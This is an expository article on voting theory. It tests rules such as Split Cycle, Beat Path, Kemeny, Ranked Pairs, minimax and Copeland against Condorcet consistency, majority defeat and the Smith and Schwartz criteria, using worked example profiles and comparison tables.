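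With ties, an election can have both kinds of set. One example is the election with the six ballots abcd, bcda, acdb, cdba, adbc and dbca. Candidate a ties with everyone, while b, c and d beat one another in a cycle, each by four votes to two. The winning set {a} satisfies the choice form, but an acyclic explanation requires at least one of b, c and d to win as well, because they lose only to one another. Weak Condorcet winner consistency, which lets only unbeaten candidates win if there are any, requires a to win alone. Therefore, no rule can satisfy that axiom and always have an acyclic, majority-backed explanation.

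In Profile 3, by contrast, {a} has such an explanation, because a defeats b, b defeats c, and c defeats d. Supporters of d can trace their loss back to a, but only through b and c, and d defeats b head to head.

A rule that sometimes elects one candidate from a cycle cannot always give the simpler explanation that each loser lost directly to a winner. In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate beats only one of the other two, so a single winner beats only one of the two losers.

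The theorem also applies to one profile at a time. Because suitable defeats are chosen after the winners are known, a rule can pass this test in every profile and still treat b's victory over c as a defeat in one profile but not in another for no good reason.

### Coherent Defeat

Coherent Defeat, the axiom that Ding and colleagues use in characterising Split Cycle, requires x to defeat y whenever x beats y and no majority cycle contains both. Since x beats y, any majority path from y back to x would complete a cycle, so the axiom applies exactly when there is no such path.

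Ding and colleagues justify the axiom by treating a majority for x over y as an argument that x defeats y. A majority path from y back to x is an argument against this, because counting every step as a defeat would produce a cycle. If these are the only kinds of argument, nothing counts against x defeating y when there is no path back. Ding and colleagues credit Jobst Heitzig with stating essentially the same principle in 2002.

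A supporter of the Borda rule would reject the premise, since the positions of other candidates on the ballots could also count against x. Someone who accepts the premise may still find the axiom too weak. For example, suppose x beats y by 1,000 votes, y beats z by 2 and z beats x by 2. The two small majorities complete a cycle, so Coherent Defeat does not require x to defeat y.

Coherent Defeat implies the Smith criterion. Let x be in the Smith set and y outside it, so that x beats y. No majority path leads from an outsider to a member, so x defeats y by Coherent Defeat. Every candidate outside the Smith set therefore loses.

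For winning sets, Coherent Defeat requires a candidate y to lose whenever some candidate x beats y and y has no majority path back to x. The untrapped set consists of the candidates who have a majority path back to everyone who beats them, so the axiom requires all winners to belong to this set. Since the untrapped set contains the Schwartz set and lies inside the Smith set, the axiom is weaker than the Schwartz criterion and stronger than the Smith criterion.

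| Number of winning sets allowed | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz criterion | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Coherent Defeat | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smith criterion | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Condorcet consistency | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Majority-backed defeats without cycles | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Choice form of majority defeat | 2 | 15 | 8 |

In the first four rows, each condition implies the next, and at least one profile separates each neighbouring pair. Profile 3 separates the Schwartz criterion from Coherent Defeat, because c and d are in the untrapped set but not in the Schwartz set. Profile 1 separates Coherent Defeat from the Smith criterion, because c is in the Smith set even though b beats c and c has no majority path back to b.

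Split Cycle satisfies Coherent Defeat because it discards only victories that belong to a cycle. Ding and colleagues prove that Beat Path and Ranked Pairs satisfy it too. Beat Path does so because, if x beats y and no path leads back, the strongest path from x to y has positive strength, while the strength from y to x is zero.

The Schwartz set also has a natural defeat relation that satisfies the axiom. In this relation, x defeats y when a majority path leads from x to y and none leads back. This means x can defeat y even if no majority prefers x to y. In Profile 3, a defeats c because a beats b and b beats c, although the voters split evenly between a and c.

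### Strong stability or the Schwartz criterion

Strong stability for winners requires that a winner keep winning when a newcomer joins who does not beat them. Holliday and Pacuit prove that no anonymous and neutral rule satisfies both strong stability and the Schwartz criterion.

Profile 3 shows that no rule that treats voters and candidates equally can satisfy both strong stability and the Schwartz criterion. Deleting a from its ballots leaves 2 cdb, 2 dbc and 2 bcd, which is Condorcet's cycle with every ballot doubled, so such a rule must elect b, c and d. When a is restored, it ties with c and with d, so strong stability requires both of them to keep winning. But the Schwartz set of Profile 3 is {a}, so the Schwartz criterion requires both to lose.

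The conflict remains even if a rule treats voters or candidates unequally. Any rule must elect someone from the three-candidate cycle. If it elects c or d, the same contradiction follows in Profile 3. If it elects b, adding a to the same six ballots in different positions gives 2 abcd, 1 cadb, 1 cdba and 2 dbac. Now a beats c and ties with b and d. Strong stability requires b to keep winning, but the Schwartz set is again {a}. So no voting correspondence satisfies both conditions.

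The conflict depends on ties. Holliday and Pacuit point out that electing the whole Schwartz set satisfies ordinary stability, which only requires a winner to keep winning when the added candidate is one the winner beats.

Electing the whole Smith set satisfies strong stability. Suppose x is in the Smith set before y joins, y does not beat x, and x is outside the Smith set afterwards. Every member of the new Smith set beats x, so y is not a member. The new Smith set was therefore already dominant before y joined, so it contains the old Smith set. This is a contradiction, because x is in the old set but not in the new one.

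Holliday and Pacuit reject the Schwartz criterion because they think defeat should be direct. Half the voters in Profile 3 prefer c to a, so Holliday and Pacuit do not think a should exclude c by beating b. They also endorse weak IIA, a condition Nick Baigent proposed in 1987. Under weak IIA, if each voter ranks x and y the same way in both of two elections, x cannot defeat y in one while y defeats x in the other.

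This condition, together with equal treatment of voters and candidates, implies that a cannot defeat c in Profile 3. If a did defeat c, then exchanging the two names on every ballot would make c defeat a, by neutrality. The three voters who originally ranked a above c could then trade ballots with the other three without changing the result, by anonymity. Every voter would now rank a and c as they did at the start, but c would defeat a.

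This argument does not settle the dispute over the winning set, because {a} can also be explained by direct defeats alone: a defeats b, b defeats c, and c defeats d. A better objection to {a} is that b could not defeat c before a joined, because equal treatment rules out any defeat in the symmetrical three-candidate cycle. If b defeats c in Profile 3, a's arrival has made b's victory over c count as a defeat. Yet a beats b and ties with c, so it is hard to see why a's arrival should hurt c.

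A supporter of the Schwartz criterion can reply that an even split between a and c does not make their claims equal, because a is the only candidate whom no majority would replace. If c won, a majority would prefer to replace c with b, and another majority would then replace b with a. In the series of majority votes that Ward studied, the group could therefore leave c for good but could never leave a.

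Weak Condorcet winner consistency also requires a to win alone in Profile 3, so it conflicts with strong stability too.

The reply is most persuasive for a committee that can keep revising its decision, because the committee might move from c to b and then to a. It is less persuasive for a single election followed by a tiebreak. There the question is whether to exclude c before the tiebreak, and c's supporters can point out that a did not beat c and that, although b beat c, b also lost.

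A rule can satisfy both axioms if we drop either strong stability or the Schwartz criterion. The rule that elects the whole Schwartz set satisfies Condorcet consistency and majority defeat, but not strong stability. Split Cycle satisfies both axioms and strong stability, but not the Schwartz criterion. In Profile 3, it elects a, c and d.

### Electing everyone whom a majority ranks above a winner

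Under a different kind of condition, if b wins and a majority prefers a to b, then a must also win. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) call this pairwise majority dominance efficiency. They study it in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, as part of their work on combining people's moral preferences to guide automated decisions.

Under their definition, candidate a dominates b if at least as many voters prefer a to b as prefer b to a, so tied candidates dominate each other. The condition therefore requires any candidate who beats or ties with a winner to win too. Every winner must then beat every loser, so a rule satisfies the condition exactly when its winning set is always a dominant set.

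Every dominant set contains the Smith set, so the condition implies the choice form of majority defeat and guarantees an acyclic explanation of the losses. It does not imply Condorcet consistency, because electing every candidate always satisfies it. The Smith criterion requires the winners to lie inside the Smith set, and efficiency requires them to include all of it, so the only rule that satisfies both elects exactly the Smith set.

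Fioravanti and colleagues state that "the Schwartz voting rule" is efficient, but they use the name differently from most authors. Their Schwartz set is the smallest set whose members beat every outsider, which is the Smith set. Under the usual definition, the rule that elects the Schwartz set is not efficient. In Profile 1 it elects a and b but not c, although c ties with a.

The condition is very demanding when majority preferences form a cycle. Fioravanti and colleagues show that minimax, Black's rule and five other well-known rules violate it. In one of their examples, three voters cast the ballots abcde, edacb and bcdea. Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e and e beats a, so no candidate beats all the others. Black's rule therefore uses Borda scores and elects b alone, although a beats b by two votes to one. The Smith set contains all five candidates, and an efficient rule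 must elect them all. More generally, a rule violates the condition if it ever uses margins or scores to choose among the members of the Smith set.

If ties did not count, a rule would only have to elect the candidates who beat a winner. The winning set would then have to be undominated but not necessarily dominant. The rule that elects the Schwartz set would satisfy this weaker condition, but the condition would no longer imply majority defeat. In Profile 1 it would allow a to win alone, since nobody beats a, even though nobody beats b either. Majority defeat does not imply this version either. In Profile 2 the choice form allows d to win alone, although a, b and c all beat d.

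Fioravanti and colleagues also define a stronger version of efficiency, under which a candidate who loses to any other candidate must lose the election, and tied candidates must win or lose together. No rule can satisfy it in every election, because it sometimes requires every candidate to lose. This happens in Condorcet's cycle and also in Profile 1, which has no majority cycle. In Profile 1, c loses to b, so c must lose the election. Then a must lose because a ties with c, and b must lose because b ties with a.

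These difficulties disappear when the relation "beats or ties with" is transitive, meaning that if a beats or ties with b, and b beats or ties with c, then a beats or ties with c. The candidates then form a ranking with possible ties, and those in first place are exactly the unbeaten candidates. They also make up the Smith set and the Schwartz set. Fioravanti and colleagues show that in this case, minimax, Black's rule and the other five rules elect exactly these candidates.

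## Well-known rules tested against both axioms

When there are no pairwise ties, every Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies the choice form of majority defeat. Whether such a rule satisfies it when ties occur depends on how the rule treats an unbeaten candidate who ties with a rival.

The relation form concerns a rule's defeats as well as its winners, so the verdicts below use the defeat relation that comes most directly from each rule's definition, such as having a higher score or rank.

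### Rules that demand more than a majority

A rule that elects every candidate satisfies majority defeat trivially, since nobody loses. It is not Condorcet consistent, because a Condorcet winner never wins alone.

Under the Pareto rule, x defeats y only if every voter ranks x above y. Holliday and Pacuit think this could suit a small club that values unanimity, but it would rule out very few candidates where voters disagree. A unanimous preference is also a majority preference, so the relation form holds. But if two voters rank abc and one ranks bac, a is the Condorcet winner and b also wins, because one voter prefers b to a.

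A supermajority rule counts x as defeating y when more than some fixed share of the voters prefer x. The share must be high enough to leave someone undefeated. Suppose k candidates defeat one another in a cycle. A ranking has no cycles, so each voter agrees with at most k − 1 of these defeats, and at least one defeat has the support of at most (k − 1)/k of the voters. With m candidates, requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the voters therefore rules out every cycle, which means more than two thirds for three candidates and more than nine tenths for ten. If there are at least as many candidates as voters, only a unanimous preference produces a defeat, and the rule becomes the Pareto rule.

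The largest majority in the Burlington example is 66 of every 100 voters, just short of two thirds, so a two-thirds rule elects all three candidates there. Like the Pareto rule, the two-thirds rule satisfies both forms of majority defeat but not Condorcet consistency, because a Condorcet winner's majority over another candidate can be too small to count as a defeat.

### Black and Copeland

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidates with the highest Borda score. Copeland's rule elects the candidates with the most pairwise wins minus losses. Both are Condorcet consistent, Black's by definition and Copeland's because only a Condorcet winner can win every contest.

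Borda and Copeland both violate majority defeat in Profile 1, where they elect only b although no alternative beats a. The Borda scores for b, a and c are 3, 2 and 1, and the Copeland scores are 1, 0 and −1.

Copeland's rule, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie, gives the same result. Giving a tie some other value t does not help unless t is 1. In Profile 1, b has 1 + t points and a has 2t, so b leads whenever t is less than 1. If t is 1, the rule elects the candidates with the fewest losses, who are exactly the unbeaten candidates if there are any.

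The method in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) takes the candidates with the most wins and elects the one with the smallest loss. It also elects b alone in Profile 1, because a has no wins.

The result is harder to defend in the following six-candidate election than in Profile 1, where b has a reasonable claim to win. All pairs not listed are ties.

| Candidate | Beats | Loses to | Copeland score |
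|---|---|---|---|
| a | e | nobody | 1 |
| e | d | a | 0 |
| d | f, g, h | e | 2 |
| f, g and h | nobody | d | −1 each |

Ten voters, in five pairs, can produce this graph with margins of 2. Copeland's rule elects d alone, although a is the only unbeaten candidate and there is no majority cycle. Candidate d leads because it beats f, g and h, while a only ties with them. Each further candidate that d beats and a ties with would add a point to d's score and nothing to a's. The Schwartz set is {a}, so Copeland's rule also violates the Schwartz criterion. It still satisfies the Smith criterion, because every member of the Smith set has a higher score than every outsider.

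Black's rule violates even the Smith criterion. Suppose a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, each by 1, and each also beats d and e by 1, while d beats e by 7. There is no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule compares Borda scores, which rank the candidates in the same order as the sums of their margins. These sums are 2 for each of a, b and c, and 4 for d, so d wins despite losing to all three members of the Smith set.

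The name "Black's rule" can also refer to a version that does satisfy majority defeat. Fioravanti and colleagues use what Felsenthal and Tideman call the revised Black rule, which elects all the unbeaten candidates if there are any and otherwise uses Borda scores. This version elects both a and b in Profile 1.

Black's original rule and Copeland's rule can drop an unbeaten candidate only when there is no Condorcet winner. Of the real elections collected in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% have a Condorcet winner and another 8% have an unbeaten candidate but no Condorcet winner. That 8% rises to 15% for elections based on the Tour de France and 28% for those based on city rankings. So the difference between the two axioms can matter in practice for data of this kind.

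### Minimax

Minimax compares candidates only by their worst loss, and a tie does not count as a loss, so the rule elects exactly the unbeaten candidates if there are any. *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013) calls a rule with this property "weakCondorcet-consistent", and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) calls it a "weak-Condorcet extension". The property implies both Condorcet consistency and the choice form of majority defeat.

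The usual defeat relation for minimax, in which x defeats y if x's worst loss is smaller than y's, violates the relation form. In Profile 2, d defeats a, b and c, although each of them beats d. Electing d there also violates the Smith criterion.

Electing only unbeaten candidates also has a drawback when there are ties. In one election from the previous section, a ties with everyone while b, c and d form a cycle. If every voter reverses their ballot, the cycle changes direction but a still ties with everyone, so Minimax elects a alone both times. This violates reversal symmetry, which requires a sole winner to lose when all the ballots are reversed.

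*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) gives this problem as a reason to sometimes let beaten candidates win alongside unbeaten ones. Another reason concerns clones, candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. If three clones who beat one another in a cycle replace an unbeaten candidate, each of the three is beaten.

### Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs

Kemeny's rule finds the rankings with the fewest total disagreements with the ballots, counting one disagreement for each pair of candidates that a ballot and a ranking order differently. It elects every candidate who comes first in at least one of these rankings. Equivalently, these rankings maximize the sum of the margins of higher-ranked candidates over lower-ranked ones.

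Every unbeaten candidate wins under this rule. Moving an unbeaten candidate x to the top of a best ranking changes only the comparisons between x and the candidates previously above x. None of them beats x, so the total cannot fall, and the new ranking is also a best one. If x beats everyone, moving x up to first place raises the total, so only rankings with x on top can be best and the rule is Condorcet consistent. It also satisfies the Smith criterion, because if a candidate outside the Smith set is ranked directly above a member, swapping the two raises the total.

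Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) recount in *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* that H. Peyton Young interpreted Kemeny's rule in 1988 as finding the ranking most likely to be correct. This is compatible with the earlier result that no Condorcet-consistent rule can be a maximum likelihood estimator, because that result concerns sets of winners rather than the whole rankings Young considered.

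Nicolaus Tideman's Ranked Pairs builds a ranking one pair at a time, starting with the largest margin. It places the winner of each pairwise contest above the loser unless this would create a cycle with earlier placements, in which case it places the loser above the winner. Tied pairs come last. When several pairs have equal margins, the result can depend on the order in which they are considered. The version that Holliday and Pacuit use considers every possible order and elects each candidate who comes first in at least one resulting ranking.

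Under this version, an unbeaten candidate x always wins. While the rule works through the pairs with a winner, it never places anyone above x. It could do so only if placing x above a candidate y created a cycle, but then someone would already have to be above x. When the rule reaches the ties, one possible order takes x's ties first and places x above each candidate it ties with. So x comes first in at least one ranking, and a Condorcet winner comes first in all of them. The same reasoning shows that no candidate outside the Smith set ends up above a member of it.

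With a single fixed tiebreak, Ranked Pairs produces only one ranking and one winner, so either a or b must lose in Profile 1. Another version, by Zavist and Tideman, takes its tiebreaks from one designated voter's ballot, so that adding or removing clones cannot distort the result. To treat voters equally, Tideman suggested electing every candidate who wins under at least one choice of designated voter. This can still exclude an unbeaten candidate. If the two ballots are bac and cab, every pair ties, so the designated voter's ballot decides the whole ranking and a never comes first.

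Kemeny's rule and Ranked Pairs both violate the Schwartz criterion in Profile 3, where the Schwartz set is {a}. The best Kemeny rankings are abcd, acdb, cadb, cdab, adbc and dabc, each with a total of 4, so a, c and d all win. Ranked Pairs elects the same three candidates.

Suppose a beats b by 5, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1. Both rules produce the ranking abc. If each candidate defeats everyone ranked below it, a defeats c although a majority prefers c to a, which violates the relation form. One could instead count only the majorities that agree with the ranking, so that a defeats b and b defeats c. When there are no ties, each candidate in either rule's ranking beats the next one down, so every losing candidate is still defeated under this narrower relation.

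### Beat Path and repeated Schwartz sets

Under Beat Path, often called the Schulze rule, x defeats y if x's strongest majority path to y is stronger than y's strongest majority path to x. Organisations including the Debian Project have used it.

No majority path leads to an unbeaten candidate, so no one can defeat that candidate under Beat Path. A Condorcet winner also has a direct path to every rival, so it defeats them all. Beat Path satisfies the Schwartz criterion for a similar reason. If x is outside the Schwartz set, some candidate has a majority path to x but x has no path back, so that candidate defeats x.

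The relation form fails in the cycle with margins of 5, 3 and 1. The path from a through b to c has strength 3, because that is its smallest margin, while c's direct path to a has strength 1. So a defeats c, even though a majority prefers c to a.

Beat Path's winners can nevertheless always be explained by a different set of defeats that are all backed by majorities and form no cycle. As the previous section showed, such an explanation requires at least one winner in each minimal undominated set. No path enters such a set from outside, so its members can be defeated only by each other. Since Beat Path's defeats form no cycle, at least one member is undefeated. In the example, a still wins if the only defeats are a's defeat of b and b's defeat of c.

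Goto and colleagues prove that taking Schwartz sets repeatedly finds Beat Path's winners. The procedure first removes every candidate outside the majority graph's Schwartz set. It then deletes the victories with the smallest remaining margin and keeps only the Schwartz set of the new graph. These two steps repeat until no victories remain. In the cycle with margins of 5, 3 and 1, all three candidates survive at first. Deleting c's victory over a leaves a → b → c, whose Schwartz set is {a}.

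Deleting all victories with margins up to s leaves only the paths stronger than s. If y then has a path to x and x has none back, y's strongest path to x is stronger than x's strongest path to y, so y defeats x. Unbeaten candidates win because deleting victories never gives them a loss, so they stay in the Schwartz set in every round.

According to Goto and colleagues, people had long discussed this relationship informally, and Schulze had described it in 2003 without a full proof. Their procedure begins with a larger graph, which has an arrow from x to y whenever at least one voter prefers x to y, labeled with the number of voters who do. In this graph, the first step removes only candidates whom every voter ranks below all the survivors. They show that starting with the majority graph gives the same winners.

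They also show that removing a candidate outside the Schwartz set of their larger graph never changes Beat Path's winners. This is not true of the usual Schwartz set. In Profile 3, b is outside the usual Schwartz set and Beat Path elects only a. If b withdraws, c becomes unbeaten and Beat Path elects both a and c.

### Split Cycle

Split Cycle requires a larger margin for a defeat only when the two candidates are in a majority cycle together. Candidate x defeats y if x beats y by a margin larger than the smallest margin in each majority cycle that contains both of them. A cycle here visits each of its candidates only once before returning to its start. If no cycle contains both x and y, any positive margin is enough.

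To find the defeats, one marks the victory with the smallest margin in each cycle, or all such victories if several are tied. After checking every cycle, one discards the marked victories, and the rest are defeats. One waits until the end because discarding a victory early could break another cycle before one has marked the victory with the smallest margin in it.

Suppose b beats a by 10, c beats b by 8, d beats c by 12, a beats c by 6, and a and b each beat d by 4. This election has three majority cycles, arranged as in one of Holliday and Pacuit's examples.

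| Majority cycle | Margins in order | Victory to discard |
|---|---|---|
| b → a → c → b | 10, 6, 8 | a over c |
| b → d → c → b | 4, 12, 8 | b over d |
| b → a → d → c → b | 10, 4, 12, 8 | a over d |

The remaining defeats are b over a, c over b and d over c, so d wins alone. Defeat is not transitive here, because d defeats c and c defeats b, but d does not defeat b, who beats d.

Split Cycle can also be applied without listing the cycles, since x defeats y exactly when the margin of x over y is larger than the strength of the strongest majority path from y back to x. Beat Path makes the same comparison but replaces the direct margin with the strength of the strongest path from x to y. In the cycle with margins of 5, 3 and 1, both rules elect a, but a defeats c only under Beat Path. Split Cycle discards c's victory over a, so neither defeats the other, and c loses because b defeats it.

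Split Cycle satisfies the relation form by definition, so every unbeaten candidate wins. There is always at least one winner because defeats cannot form a cycle. If they did, every margin in the cycle would have to be larger than the smallest one, which is impossible. A Condorcet winner belongs to no majority cycle, so they defeat every other candidate and win alone.

In Profile 3, Split Cycle discards the three equal victories in the cycle b → c → d → b, so the only remaining defeat is a's defeat of b. Candidates a, c and d win, which violates the Schwartz criterion.

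| Winners | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | a, b | d | a |
| Kemeny | a, b | a, b, c | a, c, d |
| Ranked Pairs, every tiebreak | a, b | a, b, c | a, c, d |
| Beat Path | a, b | a, b, c | a |
| Split Cycle | a, b | a, b, c | a, c, d |

For a given majority graph, the candidates that Split Cycle can elect as the margins vary are the members of the untrapped set. With the majority graph of Profile 3, a always wins and b never does, whatever the margins are. Candidate c also wins if b's victory over c has the smallest margin in the cycle, and d also wins if c's victory over d has the smallest margin.

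Without pairwise ties, suitable margins can make any member x of the untrapped set the only winner. Holliday and Pacuit measure each candidate's distance from x as the length of the shortest majority path from x. A victory gets a margin of 3 if the loser is one step further from x than the winner, and 1 otherwise. Every candidate y other than x then loses by 3 to some candidate z who is one step closer to x. Any path from y back to z must include a step that does not lead further from x. That step has a margin of 1, so z defeats y. Nobody defeats x, because x loses only by margins of 1 and has a path back to everyone who beats x.

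Ties can prevent x from winning alone. In Profile 1, a and b both win for every possible margin of b over c.

### Dodgson and Young

Dodgson's rule counts the minimum number of swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots needed to make each candidate the Condorcet winner. Young's rule instead counts the minimum number of voters that must be removed. Both rules elect the candidates with the lowest count.

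Some definitions instead require only that the changes make the candidate unbeaten. Under that version of either rule, an unbeaten candidate needs no changes and everyone else needs at least one, so the rule elects exactly the unbeaten candidates if there are any. It therefore satisfies Condorcet consistency and the choice form. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* defines Young's rule this way, but *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* requires the changes to make the candidate a Condorcet winner.

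When the target is a Condorcet winner, both Dodgson's rule and Young's rule can drop an unbeaten candidate. In Profile 1, b needs one swap to become the Condorcet winner, a needs two and c needs three, so Dodgson's rule elects b alone. Young's rule elects both a and b, because removing either voter makes the other voter's favourite the Condorcet winner. But with the ballots bac and cab, where all pairs tie, Young's rule elects b and c and drops a, because removing one voter makes b or c the Condorcet winner and no removal makes a the Condorcet winner.

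Fioravanti and colleagues, drawing on Fishburn and on Felsenthal and Tideman, list Dodgson's and Young's rules among those that elect exactly the unbeaten candidates whenever there are any. This is true of the versions whose goal is to make a candidate unbeaten. But under their own definition of Dodgson's rule, the goal is to make a candidate beat everyone, which gives {b} in Profile 1. As they word it, Young's rule removes candidates instead of voters. This also gives {b}, because b qualifies once a is removed, while a qualifies only once both rivals are removed.

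Both versions of both rules violate the Smith criterion. Suppose that a, b and c beat one another in a cycle, each by 7, that all three beat d by 1, and that at least two voters rank d last. Moving d from last to first on one ballot takes three swaps and makes d the Condorcet winner. Each of the others needs at least four swaps to overturn its loss by 7, so Dodgson's rule elects d. Young's rule also elects d. Removing one voter who ranks d last makes d unbeaten, and removing two makes d the Condorcet winner. The others need seven removals to become unbeaten and eight to become the Condorcet winner.

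### Versions of the uncovered set

When there are ties, the uncovered set has several possible definitions, and Holliday and Pacuit compare two. In both definitions, y covers x from the left if every candidate who beats y also beats x.

In Donald Gillies's version, x loses if some candidate both beats x and covers x from the left. Every defeat therefore has majority support, and both forms of majority defeat hold. In Fishburn's version, x loses if some y covers x from the left and x does not cover y in return, even if y does not beat x.

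Fishburn's version still satisfies the choice form. If nobody beats x, then any y that covers x is unbeaten too, so x also covers y. But in Profile 1, a defeats c although the two tie, which violates the relation form. Even so, a defeat never goes against a majority. If y covered x and x beat y, x would have to beat itself, which is impossible.

Fioravanti and colleagues conclude that Fishburn's rule drops a in an example with the ballots abcd and bcda. But no candidate beats a in that election, so a should win under Fishburn's definition.

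Another rule compares candidates by whom they beat instead of by who beats them. It excludes x if some y beats everyone x beats and at least one more candidate. In Profile 1, a beats nobody and b beats c, so b excludes a and majority defeat fails. The two comparisons are equivalent when there are no ties, so it is easy to overlook how much the choice between them matters in a small committee.

Gillies's and Fishburn's versions of the uncovered set both satisfy Condorcet consistency and the Smith criterion but not the Schwartz criterion. Gillies's version fails the Schwartz criterion in Profile 3, where it elects a, c and d. For Fishburn's, suppose that a, b and c form a cycle a → b → c → a and that a also beats d, who ties with b and c. The Schwartz set is {a, b, c}. But a is the only candidate who beats either b or d, so b and d cover each other and all four candidates win.

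### Plurality, instant runoff and Borda

Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda rule can each reject a Condorcet winner, which violates both axioms. In the Burlington example, plurality elects the Republican and instant runoff elects the Progressive, although the Democrat beats both. Plurality counts only first choices, and instant runoff can eliminate a candidate before using most of the preferences that favour them. The Borda rule uses every preference, but a large lead over weak candidates can outweigh a loss to a strong one. This happened in the four-voter example, where x won although three voters ranked y first.

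Borda is still closer to respecting majorities than plurality is. It never elects a Condorcet loser, because a Condorcet loser's margins are all negative and the candidates' total margins sum to zero, so another candidate always has a higher Borda score. According to *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026), Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that every other scoring rule elects a Condorcet loser in some profile. Plurality does so in Profile 2, where it elects d.

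Nanson's rule, a small change to the Borda rule, satisfies both axioms. It removes every candidate whose Borda score is below average, recalculates the scores and repeats until all the remaining candidates have equal scores. An unbeaten candidate's margins never add up to less than zero, which is the average, so the candidate survives every round. A Condorcet winner's margins add up to more than zero as long as any rival remains, so the count continues until only the Condorcet winner is left. If the rule also removed candidates with exactly average scores, it would drop a in Profile 1, where a has 2 points and the average is 2.

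Nanson's rule satisfies the Smith criterion because the average score of the Smith set's members is above the overall average while any outsider remains. It violates the Schwartz criterion in Profile 3, where it removes b, then d, and elects a and c. If a candidate counts as defeating those it outlasts, the rule also violates the relation form.

### The verdicts compared

The table also includes the rules that elect the whole Smith set or the whole Schwartz set. Each member of the Smith set defeats each outsider. The verdict for the Schwartz set depends on the path-based defeats described in the previous section.

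| Rule | Condorcet consistency | Majority defeat, choice form | Majority defeat, relation form | Smith criterion | Schwartz criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pareto rule | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Supermajority above (m − 1)/m | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Black | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Revised Black | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | yes | no |
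| Dodgson or Young, aiming for a Condorcet winner | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Dodgson or Young, aiming for an unbeaten candidate | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Nanson | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ranked Pairs, every tiebreak | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Beat Path | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
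| Uncovered set (Gillies) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uncovered set (Fishburn) | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Whole Smith set | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Whole Schwartz set | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Plurality | no | no | no | no | no |
| Instant runoff | no | no | no | no | no |
| Borda | no | no | no | no | no |

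## Which rules remain when further axioms are added

Of the 21 entries in the comparison table, 12 satisfy both Condorcet consistency and the choice form of majority defeat. They include minimax, which can elect a Condorcet loser, and the rule that elects the whole Smith set, which can include almost every candidate. Theorists have narrowed these 12 by adding axioms, and the result depends on which ones they add. Requiring that voters cannot gain by lying leads to the Smith set, while conditions on individual defeats lead to Split Cycle.

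### Rules that voters cannot manipulate

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, among rules that always elect one candidate, only dictatorships are strategyproof when there are at least three candidates and each of them can win. A dictatorship always elects one particular voter's favourite.

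Rules that return sets require a definition of when a voter prefers one set to another. Brandt and Lederer use one named after Peter Fishburn. A voter prefers X to Y if they prefer every candidate who is only in X to every candidate in Y, and every candidate in X to every candidate who is only in Y. A voter with the ballot abc therefore prefers {a} to {a, b} and {a, b} to {b, c}, but has no preference between {b} and {a, c}. The definition makes sense if a chair breaks ties by a ranking that the voter doesn't know. The chair might choose a or c from {a, c}, so the voter can't tell whether {b} would be better.

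Most rules are manipulable even under this cautious definition. Suppose that, of five voters, two truly rank the candidates abc, two cab and one bca. Then a beats b by 3, b beats c by 1 and c beats a by 1, so minimax and Split Cycle both elect a and c. If the bca voter submits cba instead, c beats both rivals and wins alone. That voter prefers this result because they prefer c to a. Under the rule that elects the whole Smith set, the same lie changes the winners from {a, b, c} to {c}. This is not an improvement by Fishburn's definition, because the voter prefers b to c.

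A dominant set is a set of candidates who each beat every candidate outside it, and a dominant set rule always elects such a set. The rule is robust if, whenever the winners in one profile form a dominant set in another, nobody outside that set wins in the second profile. The rule that elects the Smith set is robust, and so is the rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and everyone otherwise. A rule that elects a candidate alone if they beat every rival by more than 2 votes, and everyone otherwise, is a dominant set rule but isn't robust, because if x's smallest lead falls from 4 votes to 2, {x} is still dominant but everyone wins.

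In their main theorem, Brandt and Lederer prove that a margin-based, neutral and homogeneous rule under which each candidate wins alone in some profile is strategyproof if and only if it is a robust dominant set rule. A rule is homogeneous if copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the winners.

These rules satisfy both axioms. Every winner beats every loser, which gives the choice form of majority defeat. If x is a Condorcet winner in a profile, then {x} is dominant there. Since x wins alone in some profile, robustness implies that x wins alone in this one too, which gives Condorcet consistency.

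One direction of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the honest result is D, and a voter gains by lying to get a smaller set D′ inside D. The voter must then prefer everyone in D′ to everyone the lie removes. Each member of D′ beats the removed candidates after the lie, and returning to the honest ballot can only strengthen those wins, so they also hold in the honest profile. D′ is therefore dominant in the honest profile, and robustness rules out electing anyone outside it, which contradicts the assumption that the honest result is D. A similar argument covers lies that bring in new winners.

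The converse is much harder to prove and uses strong Condorcet consistency, which requires that a candidate wins alone if and only if they are the Condorcet winner. Brandt and Lederer derive this property from strategyproofness and the other conditions of the main theorem, rather than assuming it. They then prove that the rule must always elect at least the whole Smith set. Together, these facts imply that the rule is a robust dominant set rule. The sizes of the majorities therefore cannot affect the result, although the axioms allow a rule to use them.

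Only the rule that elects the Smith set remains if neutrality and the condition about winning alone are replaced with the stronger requirement that every nonempty set of candidates be the winning set in some profile. Suppose a robust dominant set rule elects a set larger than the Smith set S in some profile. If it elected exactly S in any other profile, robustness would require it to elect only members of S in the first profile too. But it elects a larger set there, so it can never elect exactly S, which violates the stronger requirement.

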